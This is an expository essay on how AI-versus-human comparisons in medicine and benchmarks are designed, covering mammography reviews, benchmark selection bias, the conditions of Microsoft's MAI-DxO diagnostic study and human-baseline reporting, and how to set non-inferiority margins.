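Test sets may also rank radiologists differently from daily practice. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti et al., 2017) cites two earlier studies with different results. Rutter and Taplin compared 27 US radiologists' readings of 113 test mammograms with their clinical records and found a moderate correlation for specificity (0.41) but no evidence of one for sensitivity. Soh and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between several clinical and test-set measures. Even a correlation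 of 0.57 leaves two thirds of the variation in radiologists' clinical performance unexplained. The 70% of radiologists a machine outperforms on a test set are therefore not necessarily the 70% who perform worst in the clinic.

### Sixteen studies of mammograms

These effects can reverse the result of a comparison between people and AI. *Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand and Baltzer, 2023) combined 16 studies of AI systems that read mammograms without a doctor, covering 1,108,328 examinations of 497,091 women. In six reader studies, radiologists read ordinary mammograms specifically for the research. In seven historical cohorts, researchers compared the AI with readings that radiologists had already made in screening programmes.

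| | Radiologists, reader studies | AI, reader studies | Radiologists, historical cohorts | AI, historical cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 72.4% | 80.8% | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Specificity | 81.6% | 76.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |

The AI had a significantly higher AUC than radiologists in the reader studies (*p* = 0.002). Its AUC was also higher in four studies of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography (0.90 versus 0.79). In the historical cohorts, radiologists had the higher AUC, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.152).

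Yoon and colleagues take the cohort result as a sign that AI is "on par with radiologists". It is weak evidence for that, because the confidence interval for the radiologists' advantage runs from about zero to 0.14. The difference between the two designs is clearer. The comparison favours radiologists by about 0.11 more in the cohorts than in the other design, which is more than twice the standard error of roughly 0.05 calculated from the published figures. Nearly all of this shift comes from the radiologists' scores, since their AUC was 0.15 higher in the cohorts and the AI's was only 0.02 higher.

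The figure of 0.96 needs some caution. In screening, radiologists usually record whether to recall a woman, not how suspicious they are, so researchers have to infer the AUC from a curve fitted through the results of several studies. Most of that curve lies at false-alarm rates far above those at which radiologists work. At the thresholds used in practice, the AI and the radiologists performed similarly. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom had cancer, the AI would find about two more cancers than the radiologists and recall about 80 more healthy women. Which did better depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

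Several things could have made radiologists look worse in the reader studies or better in the cohorts:

- **Harder cases.** Half of the women in two of the six reader studies had cancer. Three of the six also allowed healthy cases with a benign biopsy result, in which something had already looked suspicious to a doctor.
- **Laboratory conditions.** Yoon and colleagues cite Gur's results and argue that reader studies don't represent how radiologists perform in practice.
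- **Teamwork.** Some cohorts used the consensus of the screening programme as the human result, and not one radiologist's reading.
- **Verification bias.** In the cohorts, the radiologists' own recalls helped decide which cancers doctors found.

The prevalence effect can't be the whole explanation. Radiologists raised far fewer false alarms in the clinic but missed about the same share of cancers, whereas a stricter threshold alone would have made them miss more. The AI's specificity also rose, by 19 points, and the prevalence effect can't explain that because the AI has no expectations about how common cancer is. Easier healthy cases could have caused the rise, but so could the AI's threshold, which researchers set to match the radiologists' specificity in two of the cohorts.

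Verification bias could account for a large part of the radiologists' lead, even if follow-up reveals some of the cancers they missed. Suppose that 1,000 women in a cohort have cancer, and that radiologists and an AI system each flag 700 of them, including 550 whom both flag. Doctors confirm all 700 cancers that the radiologists flagged. Follow-up reveals half of the other 300, including 75 of the 150 that only the AI flagged, which brings the number of known cancers to 850. The radiologists' measured sensitivity is 700 / 850, or 82%, and the AI's is 625 / 850, or 74%, although each flagged 70% of the women with cancer. Longer follow-up would reduce the bias.

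An earlier review by Freeman and colleagues, which Yoon and colleagues discuss, found an even larger advantage for clinical readings. Of 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than the original radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two radiologists. A review by Hickman and colleagues found that AI did better than human readers in five retrospective studies, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.85.

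Commercial interests may also affect the choice of cases. The companies that sold the AI helped design seven of the 16 studies, and the radiologists performed significantly worse in those seven. The AI did worse in them too, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Companies might choose cases that are hard for people, or they might prefer reader studies, in which radiologists score lower anyway.

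### The machine's score in enriched and ordinary samples

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, seems at first to contradict all this. It combined the AUCs of AI systems from 14 studies with 1,214,885 examinations. The average AUC was 0.891 in the five studies with enriched samples and 0.889 in the nine studies of unselected women from a screening population. The reviewers had expected enrichment to inflate the AUC but found no sign that it did (*p* = 0.94).

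The two reviews measured different things, however. The 2026 analysis examined only the AI's score, and on that measure the reviews' findings are consistent, since Yoon and colleagues also found almost the same AUC for AI in reader studies and cohorts. A study's design can change whether the AI or the humans score higher by changing only the human score. The prevalence and laboratory effects should produce this pattern because they act only on people, and so should verification bias when radiologists' recalls determine the diagnoses.

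The reviews also divided the studies differently. Yoon and colleagues separated readings made for research from readings made in the clinic, and some of their clinical cohorts included extra cancer cases. Their review classifies a Swedish study in which 8% of the women had cancer as a historical cohort, while the 2026 review classifies it as an enriched sample. So the 2026 result isn't a test of whether radiologists read differently in a laboratory.

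A *p*-value of 0.94 also does not rule out an effect of enrichment on AI. Judging by the confidence intervals of the two groups, enrichment could raise the AUC by about 0.04 or lower it by about 0.05. An effect of that size would be almost as large as the AI's lead in the reader studies.

The AI's accuracy did vary widely for other reasons. The review's 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 0.731 to 0.960. A hospital that knows only the average of 0.890 can't tell whether the AI would be much worse than its radiologists or about as good as the best results in the literature. Results were highest in Europe (0.928), followed by North America (0.906) and the rest of the world (0.840), but the reviewers warn against attributing the differences to geography. Three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data. For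 an AI system, the similarity between the test cases and its training data may matter more than the share of cancers.

The review's three human AUCs only partly fit the explanation that study design mainly affects the human score. As expected, the AUC was lower in an enriched reader study (0.81) than in a cohort with original clinical readings (0.93). But the lowest AUC, 0.74, came from an ordinary screening population.

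### How AI benchmarks select their questions

Tests of general-purpose AI rarely use a random sample of the work that people do. The test developers select questions too, sometimes using criteria that bias the comparison between AI and people more than anything in a reader study does.

Developers often make a benchmark difficult by keeping only the questions that existing models get wrong. Suppose experts and a model each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The developer keeps the 400 questions that the model got wrong. The experts still answer 60% of these correctly, while the model scores zero. The benchmark now shows the experts 60 points ahead, although they and the model scored the same on the original questions.

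The same filter can exaggerate later progress. A new model with the same ability but different mistakes would also score 60% on the 400 questions, which would look like a large improvement. In practice, mistakes overlap because some questions are hard for everyone, so both distortions would be smaller. The filter also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong key and a model answers 90% of the others correctly, the filter keeps 98 difficult questions and all 20 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 2% to 17%.

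*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this kind of effect can be, with the roles of people and machine reversed. The study compared an AI system with a hospital's original radiology reports on 3,986 patients, then built a smaller test set in which 130 of the 170 strokes were very small or very recent.

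| Sensitivity for strokes | All patients | Test set with many hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 98.4% | 80.1% |
| AI | 96.0% | 94.1% |

The AI scored two points below the reports on all patients and 14 points above them on the test set. Its specificity was only about 50% in both, against at least 97% for the reports. Jeong and colleagues had selected the test cases so that the AI's accuracy would match its accuracy on all patients, so its score could hardly have fallen. The stable score is therefore weak evidence for their view that the AI is robust when cases are difficult.

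The difficulty of the strokes doesn't explain the reports' low score either. The reports had missed only 38 of the hospital's 932 hard strokes, or 4%. A random 130 of these would include about five misses, for a sensitivity of about 97% on the test set. The published sensitivity of 80.1% implies about 34 misses, well over half of the 54 strokes that the reports missed in total. Unless that figure is an error, the test set contained a very large share of the cases that radiologists had already missed. A benchmark made of questions that models have already got wrong lowers those models' scores in the same way.

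Cases chosen because they are unusual may favour a machine with very broad knowledge, as with the published puzzle cases that Microsoft used to test its diagnostic system MAI-DxO.

Developers also prefer tasks that a program can grade, such as calculations with one answer or code that must pass a set of tests. This probably favours the model, because developers can train models on the same kinds of tasks with automatic feedback. Choosing tasks this way also leaves out work such as finding out what a client wants, which causes spectrum bias just as an unrepresentative choice of patients does in a medical study. If a model succeeds at 90% of an engineer's gradable tasks and 50% of the rest, while experts succeed at 80% of both, the model leads by ten points on a benchmark of gradable tasks. But if those tasks make up only 40% of the job, the model would succeed at 66% of the whole job, 14 points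 below the experts.

Questions that have appeared before usually favour the model, because its training data may include the benchmark or discussions of it. A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised a fifth of the test would score 68%. People can also benefit, as when a programmer has already seen a contest problem, but they tend to forget. Evans and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they left out mammograms that the same radiologist had read in both settings, at least nine months apart.

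A human baseline can help show whether a model has memorised test answers. Developers can write new questions after the model's training has ended, then give the old and new questions to the model and to people who have seen neither set. If the model and the people both score lower on the new questions by a similar amount, the new questions are probably harder. If only the model scores lower, it probably remembered some of the old answers.

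## Equal time, tools and information for people and machine

A human score depends on the test conditions as well as on the people and the cases. A radiologist who can compare a scan with one from two years earlier may notice a change that the new scan alone doesn't show. Under matched conditions, people and machine have the same time, tools and information. Studies often give them different conditions, which can favour either side.

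| Condition | Favours the machine | Favours people |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People have a short deadline | The machine has a tight limit on computation |
| References and tools | People can't look anything up | The machine has no web search |
| Information | People don't get the patient history or earlier images they usually have | The machine gets a written description of an image that people can see |
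| Practice | Developers have adjusted the machine to the test, and people are new to the interface | People get training, and the machine gets a one-line instruction |
| Pay and motivation | Pay rewards speed | Pay rewards correct answers |
| Attempts | The machine combines several tries | People can revise their answers |

A comparison under unequal conditions is still useful when the disadvantaged side wins, because its win is more convincing than it would have been on equal terms. If that side loses, the result doesn't show whether it lost because of the disadvantage or a lack of ability.

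### Comparing ability and comparing usual practice

Researchers can test people and a machine under identical limits or let each work as it normally does. Identical limits support a claim about ability, such as that the machine gives the right diagnosis more often when both have only the same written record. Normal working conditions support a claim about what would happen if a hospital switched from one to the other. The prostate study PI-CAI made roughly one comparison of each kind, and the AI's lead disappeared when the human readings came from routine practice.

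The same limits can still disadvantage one side more. A ban on textbooks restricts a doctor more than a language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of medical text. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes research that relied on text alone, although clinicians normally also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The result is good evidence about reasoning from written records, but weaker evidence about who would do better with the patient in the room.

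Equal time is hard even to define, because a model can read a long record in seconds. Giving both sides ten minutes would let the model do far more work, and giving both the same budget would favour it even more. (Some tests of general-purpose AI instead use the time that people need as a measure of how hard a task is.)

### Microsoft's diagnostic test

The best-known case of this problem is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In June 2025, King and Nori (2025) of Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than that of a group of experienced physicians.

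The details are in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses such cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each test case runs in three steps:

1. The physician or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and no improvement after treatment with antimicrobial drugs.
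2. They ask questions and order tests. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only the findings they ask for. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.
3. They commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the judge, scores it from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counts as correct.

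This is closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice exam is. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," King said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The automatic parts seem to have worked well. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses found eight potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Physicians who regraded 112 diagnoses disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought the judge was too strict.

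MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the panel's work.

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same gatekeeper through a text chat, but Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked, but they were supposed to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. On average, they did 36 cases each and spent 11.8 minutes on a case.

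The physicians were right in 19.9% of their attempts, and the best physician in 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored between 79.9% and 85.5% in its main configurations. The headline of Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025) continues "four times more accurately than doctors" but doesn't mention that the doctors were generalists who couldn't look anything up.

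### Which differences mattered

The ban on references was one of several differences between the two sides, and the 2025 results show how much some of the others could have contributed.

| Difference | Physicians | MAI-DxO at 85.5% | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One person, one diagnosis | Several independent runs, with a further panel to choose the answer | Without combining runs, the system scored 81.9% |
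| Spending | $2,963 per case | $7,184 per case | A cheaper version scored 79.9% at about $2,400 |
| Preparation | General clinical experience | Developers could refine the system on 248 of the cases | The o3 model with a short, plain prompt scored 78.6% |
| Cases | The 56 most recent | All 304 | AI systems tended to do better on the 56 |

None of these differences explains much of the 66-point gap. Combining several runs added less than four points, and the difference in cases probably put the AI at a slight disadvantage. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap either, because most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones.

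King and Nori announced that MAI-DxO also reaches the right diagnosis more cost-effectively, but the claim needs qualifying. At its highest accuracy, the system spent less than the physicians per correct diagnosis (about $8,400 against $14,900) but more than twice as much per case. A hospital that wanted to spend less on each patient would have to accept the slightly less accurate version.

The 2025 results could not show how much working without references hurt the physicians' performance. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had restricted access to textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback, all of which are part of modern medicine. Nori and colleagues had imposed the ban because physicians could have found the answers online, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries, so the study might have measured another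 AI's abilities. They wanted to assess the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". This is a reasonable defence for comparing ability, but it doesn't support a claim about doctors as they normally work.

The physician Adam Rodman made a similar distinction in Behind the Knife's *Journal review in artificial intelligence four times better than us*. He thought the ban had a decent justification and didn't necessarily count against the study. But he pointed out that Google had tested its own system against several human baselines, including people using Google search and people using the AI. Google's study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), used 302 cases from the same journal series, so a baseline with search is possible despite the risk that people would find the published answers.

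### The 2026 version

The version of the study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026 included a baseline for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. Physicians scored 36% with these references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. This version also added more typical cases from emergency departments.

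| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, closing a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. Most of the AI's lead therefore did not come from the ban, although its score went from "four times" the physicians' to "more than twice", as The Express Tribune's report puts it. If some physicians found the published cases online, references themselves added less than 14 points, and the AI's lead over physicians who use them honestly is larger than measured.

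The emergency cases come from de-identified hospital records, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*. Physicians did better on them than on the journal's puzzles, while the AI did slightly worse, which narrowed the gap further. This fits the idea that unusual cases favour a machine with very broad knowledge, and suggests that the gap could be smaller still in a family doctor's surgery. The 2025 test included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

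Carvalho and colleagues also objected that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The sample size matters less here than in most reader studies, because even the best of the 21 scored only about half as much as the AI, and a different 21 under the same rules would almost certainly have scored lower than the AI too. The objection is much stronger if it concerns the kind of doctor tested. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist, and testing more generalists would not show how well an oncologist would do.

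Nori and colleagues accept this, writing that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases. They ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The 2026 version still compares it with individuals. That isn't close to usual practice at a large teaching hospital, but it may be in a clinic where a lone doctor has no specialist to call. Nori and colleagues mention remote and under-resourced settings as places where the system could help.

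Researchers could build a specialist baseline from the published cases, which are edited transcripts of conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. At each conference, an expert physician hears the patient's history and early test results and then proposes a diagnosis, which researchers could score with the same judge. Because the experts were given the findings, their scores would show how well specialists interpret evidence, but not how well they choose questions and tests.

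In Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. If the physicians can examine their patients and use their usual tools, the study will be a step towards comparing each side as it normally works.

### How long people look at a picture

Microsoft's researchers at least described the conditions their physicians worked under, which most developers of visual tests don't do. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a person or model answers questions about images. Only 49 of the papers report a human baseline, and 28 of those don't give the number of participants. One paper states a time limit and one gives the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues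 point out that studies with missing details may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

To find out how much such details matter, they gave people 960 questions, 96 from each of ten sets, under four viewing conditions. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, usually too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

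| Image shown | Question first shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

These figures come from 100 online participants, and 20 others did the same tasks in a laboratory. The best and worst conditions differ by 14 points overall and by up to 24.4 points on a single benchmark. Lucky guesses narrow the gap. Assuming people either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 34% of the answers in the worst condition and 62% in the best.

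The conditions also changed how many of the 20 AI models beat people. Thirteen beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to limit people to 80 milliseconds, so the full 14-point difference probably exaggerates the differences between published baselines. But a developer could easily show people the question after the image without thinking about it, and that alone lowered people's scores by five points when they had unlimited time.

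Limiting each question to two answers doesn't seem to explain the effect. Another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with their original two to five options. Scores were 16 to 21 points lower than with two options, but the gap between the best and worst conditions was about the same (16.7 points, compared with 14.4).

Screen size and zoom may matter even more on some tests. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' experiment scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even in the best condition. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format, but it is hard to attribute a 38-point difference to that. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to make out the small objects on a fixed-size screen. Some of the six models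 that beat people might lose to people who could zoom in. V\* and two other benchmarks supplied only 30% of the questions, but they accounted for 76% of those that 11 of the stronger models answered correctly and most people got wrong.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, letting people take their time, and giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. For tests of fine detail, researchers should allow zoom or state that the display limited the human score. Kang and colleagues also ask researchers to report the image size, resolution, viewing distance and number of participants per question.

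### Handicaps on the machine's side

A machine can score below people because researchers gave it a poor prompt or withheld tools. In the 2025 study by Nori and colleagues, models were on average 11 points more accurate inside MAI-DxO than with a short prompt to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. The weaker models gained most, while the best model, o3, gained only about three points, which could be due to chance. A study that gives a mid-range model a plain prompt could therefore underestimate it by almost as much as the lack of references lowered the physicians' scores.

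Some medical tests restrict models much more. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers a study by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, in which chatbots listed the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The researchers had disabled web search and reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models do before they answer, and acknowledged this as a limitation. The poor results are evidence about models without those features, but a doctor using a current chatbot would normally have both.

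Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a paper that led to headlines saying that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the test had forced the model to choose a multiple-choice answer after a single message, without being able to ask a follow-up question. The team member added that the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, with about 85% of them from one.

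OpenAI has an obvious interest in a better score, but the first objection is sound if the test is meant to show what the model can do, since a triage nurse would also ask questions. The objection is weaker if the test is meant to show what happens to patients, because some people will send a chatbot one message and act on the first reply. A test of that situation should not give the model more information than those people would.

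For the machine, as for people, the right test conditions depend on the claim being made. A claim that AI can't do a task requires a serious attempt to make it succeed, with good prompts and the tools it would normally have. This matters most in safety tests, where a weak attempt can make a dangerous system look harmless. A claim about a product in daily use requires a test with the settings and prompts that ordinary users have, even if an expert could get more out of it.

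Developers who spend weeks adjusting prompts to the format of a test give the machine a form of practice, which can be unfair to people who take the same test. Those people should get practice cases and time to learn the interface, or the developers should also report how the machine does with a plain prompt, as Nori and colleagues did.

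## What margin makes "no worse than an expert" true

Even in a fair test, someone has to decide how far below the experts a machine may score and still count as no worse. Researchers often skip this decision and, as in the study with 204 radiologists, treat a difference that is not statistically significant as a match. The fewer cases they include, the less likely they are to find a significant difference, so weaker studies are more likely to claim a match.

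### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the machine is unacceptably worse, and the researchers have to disprove it. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, M, which is the largest shortfall they are willing to accept. The two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: experts' score − machine's score ≥ M
- alternative hypothesis: experts' score − machine's score < M

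The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance on drug trials, uses the 95% confidence interval for the difference between treatments. Researchers can conclude non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin, M. Under this rule, a machine whose true shortfall is exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing. A smaller study produces a wider interval, which makes it harder to pass.

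The scale below shows the machine's score minus the experts' score, with a margin of 0.05. Each bar is the confidence interval from a hypothetical study.

```
          margin     equal
 -0.10     -0.05       0       +0.05     +0.10
   +---------+---------+---------+---------+
A            :         : [===========]
B            :   [===========]
C            : [=====] :
D      [=======================]
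E      [===========]   :
F    [=====] :         :
```

| Bar | Conclusion about the machine |
|---|---|
| A | Superior to the experts, and therefore also non-inferior |
| B | Non-inferior: perhaps better, perhaps slightly worse |
| C | Non-inferior, but worse than the experts |
| D | No conclusion: perhaps better, perhaps unacceptably worse |
| E | Worse than the experts, perhaps unacceptably |
| F | Inferior by more than the margin |

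An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" for both B and D, even though B is good evidence that the machine is acceptable and D provides almost no evidence either way.

In bar C, the machine is worse than the experts, but the researchers can still truthfully call it "non-inferior" because the term's technical meaning is far from its everyday one. The FDA therefore warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely support calling a new drug "equivalent" or "similar" to the old one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the interval to lie within the margin on both sides for a claim of equivalence.

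### The study with 101 radiologists

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 in AUC in *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019). They collected nine datasets from earlier reader studies, with 2,652 examinations and readings by 101 radiologists, and ran an AI system on the same mammograms. The AI's AUC was 0.840, and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (AI minus radiologists) ran from −0.003 to 0.055.

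This result resembles bar B but is very close to bar A, because the AI was non-inferior and narrowly missed being superior. The choice of margin hardly mattered, since the AI would also have passed the non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.01. It would have failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, but only because it might have been better than the radiologists by slightly more than that.

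The conclusion applies to the average radiologist. The AI had a higher AUC than 61.4% of the 101 radiologists, so more than a third did at least as well as the AI. The conclusion also applies to radiologists reading for research, whose results could differ from those of radiologists in ordinary screening by more than the margin.

### The study with 552 readers

In Britain, everyone who reads mammograms for the national screening programme must regularly take a test called PERFORMS. *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm* (Chen, Taib and Darker, 2023) compared a commercial AI product with 552 people on two of these tests, which showed 240 breasts, 70 of them with cancer. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports the results at the developer's recommended threshold. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures.

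| Measure | Average reader | AI | *p*-value | Approximate 95% interval for the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84% | 0.34 | −17 to 5 points |
| Specificity | 76% | 89% | 0.003 | 5 to 21 points |

Neither the AUC nor the sensitivity differed significantly. With a margin of 0.05, the AI would have been non-inferior on AUC. The sensitivity result, however, resembles bar D, because the AI might find slightly more cancers than the average reader or miss more than twice as many. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the test sets were too small to show equivalence at this threshold.

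RSNA's press release, *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), gives a different sensitivity (91%) and specificity (77%) for the AI. The researchers had chosen the thresholds behind these figures to match the average reader on the same mammograms. If they set the AI's specificity to match the readers', only its sensitivity is evidence of ability. A hospital that used the recommended threshold would get the figures in the table instead.

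In the press release, Chen says that the 552 readers, 68% of those in the programme, provide "a robust performance comparison". They provide a precise estimate of how people score on these mammograms. But the estimate of the AI's sensitivity is based on 70 cancers, and recruiting more readers can't make that estimate more precise.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, is much more informative. It used ten PERFORMS tests, with 318 cancerous breasts and 1,258 readers. The developer, Lunit, paid for the study but had no part in producing it, according to the paper. The AI's sensitivity was 88.7% and the average reader's was 87.5%, again with no significant difference (*p* = 0.62). This time a rough interval for the AI's lead runs from −4 to 6 points, so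 the AI would have passed at a five-point margin.

Others easily lose the distinction between these kinds of evidence when they cite the work. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* cites both the 101-radiologist study and the first PERFORMS study as examples of AI "approaching or matching" specialists.

### How to justify a margin

The FDA's drug guidance distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole benefit of the established drug over a placebo, so a new drug that is worse by that much might have no effect. M2 is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, and it cannot be greater than M1.

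The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA took the more cautious 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug should preserve at least half of that benefit, which gave an M2 of 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of more than 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

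In mammogram reading, the closest equivalent to a placebo is guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. The radiologists in the study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues scored 0.314 higher, so a margin of 0.05 would let a program lose about 16% of their advantage over guessing. On a hard test where experts score only 0.54, the same margin would exceed M1, the experts' entire advantage over guessing, and a program that guessed could pass as non-inferior if the test were large enough.

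EFSPI, the European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to M2 in its comments on a draft of the guidance. It called M2 a subjective and often poorly understood decision, and argued that ruling out M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA kept M2 in the final version without redefining it. The FDA's defence is that these trials have no placebo group because withholding an effective treatment would be unethical, so it would make little sense to give patients a drug that has lost most of that treatment's benefit.

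The objection has even less force for AI. The useful question is how much worse than a radiologist a program should be allowed to be at reading mammograms, since nobody needs a study of 101 radiologists to find out whether it does better than chance. Answering that question requires someone to judge how much harm is tolerable.

Preserving a share of the benefit doesn't by itself make a margin acceptable. The European Medicines Agency points out that if a treatment has a very large effect, losing a large part of it may still be unacceptable. It recommends relating the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, and consulting experts or patient representatives where evidence is scarce.

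Researchers also have to choose between an absolute and a relative margin. If experts find 90% of cancers, an absolute margin of five percentage points lets the AI system miss 15 in 100 instead of 10, which is 50% more. If experts find 60%, the same margin lets it miss 45 instead of 40, which is 12.5% more. A relative margin of 20% more missed cancers would allow two more per 100 in the first case and eight more in the second. The FDA notes that relative measures may be more stable when the underlying risk differs between studies.

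The two agencies differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage, such as greater safety. Under the European draft, such an advantage can outweigh a modest loss of benefit in the final decision, but researchers cannot use an expected advantage to justify a wider margin beforehand. The European approach seems better suited to AI, where developers can almost always promise that a system will be faster or cheaper. Regulators can weigh the savings once somebody has measured them, and patients can still see how much accuracy they would give up.

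Like any other acceptance criterion, the margin has to be fixed in advance, and both agencies ask for this. In the drug trials covered by the systematic review *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, almost all researchers reported their margin, but fewer than half explained how they chose it.

### What 0.05 means in missed cancers

A margin in AUC is particularly hard to judge because AUC doesn't directly measure what happens to patients. Converting the margin into missed cancers requires a threshold and an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve.

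Suppose the ratings of healthy and diseased cases form two bell curves of the same width, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then AUC = Φ(*d* / √2). An AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a *d* of 1.24, and an AUC of 0.76 to a *d* of 1.00.

At a specificity of 80%, the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the healthy cases. The sensitivity is therefore Φ(1.24 − 0.84), or 66%, for the better reader and Φ(1.00 − 0.84), or 56%, for the worse one. The table repeats this calculation for other starting points and applies it to 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

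| Fall in AUC | Specificity | Fall in sensitivity | Extra cancers missed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 to 0.76 | 80% | 66% to 56% | 6 |
| 0.88 to 0.83 | 90% | 65% to 53% | 7 |
| 0.96 to 0.91 | 96% | 77% to 56% | 12 |

The first row is close to the radiologists' results in reader studies, and the last to their results in ordinary screening. The same margin allows twice as many missed cancers in the last row as in the first. Few people who would accept "a difference of 0.05" would accept a system that found 33 cancers where radiologists found 46.

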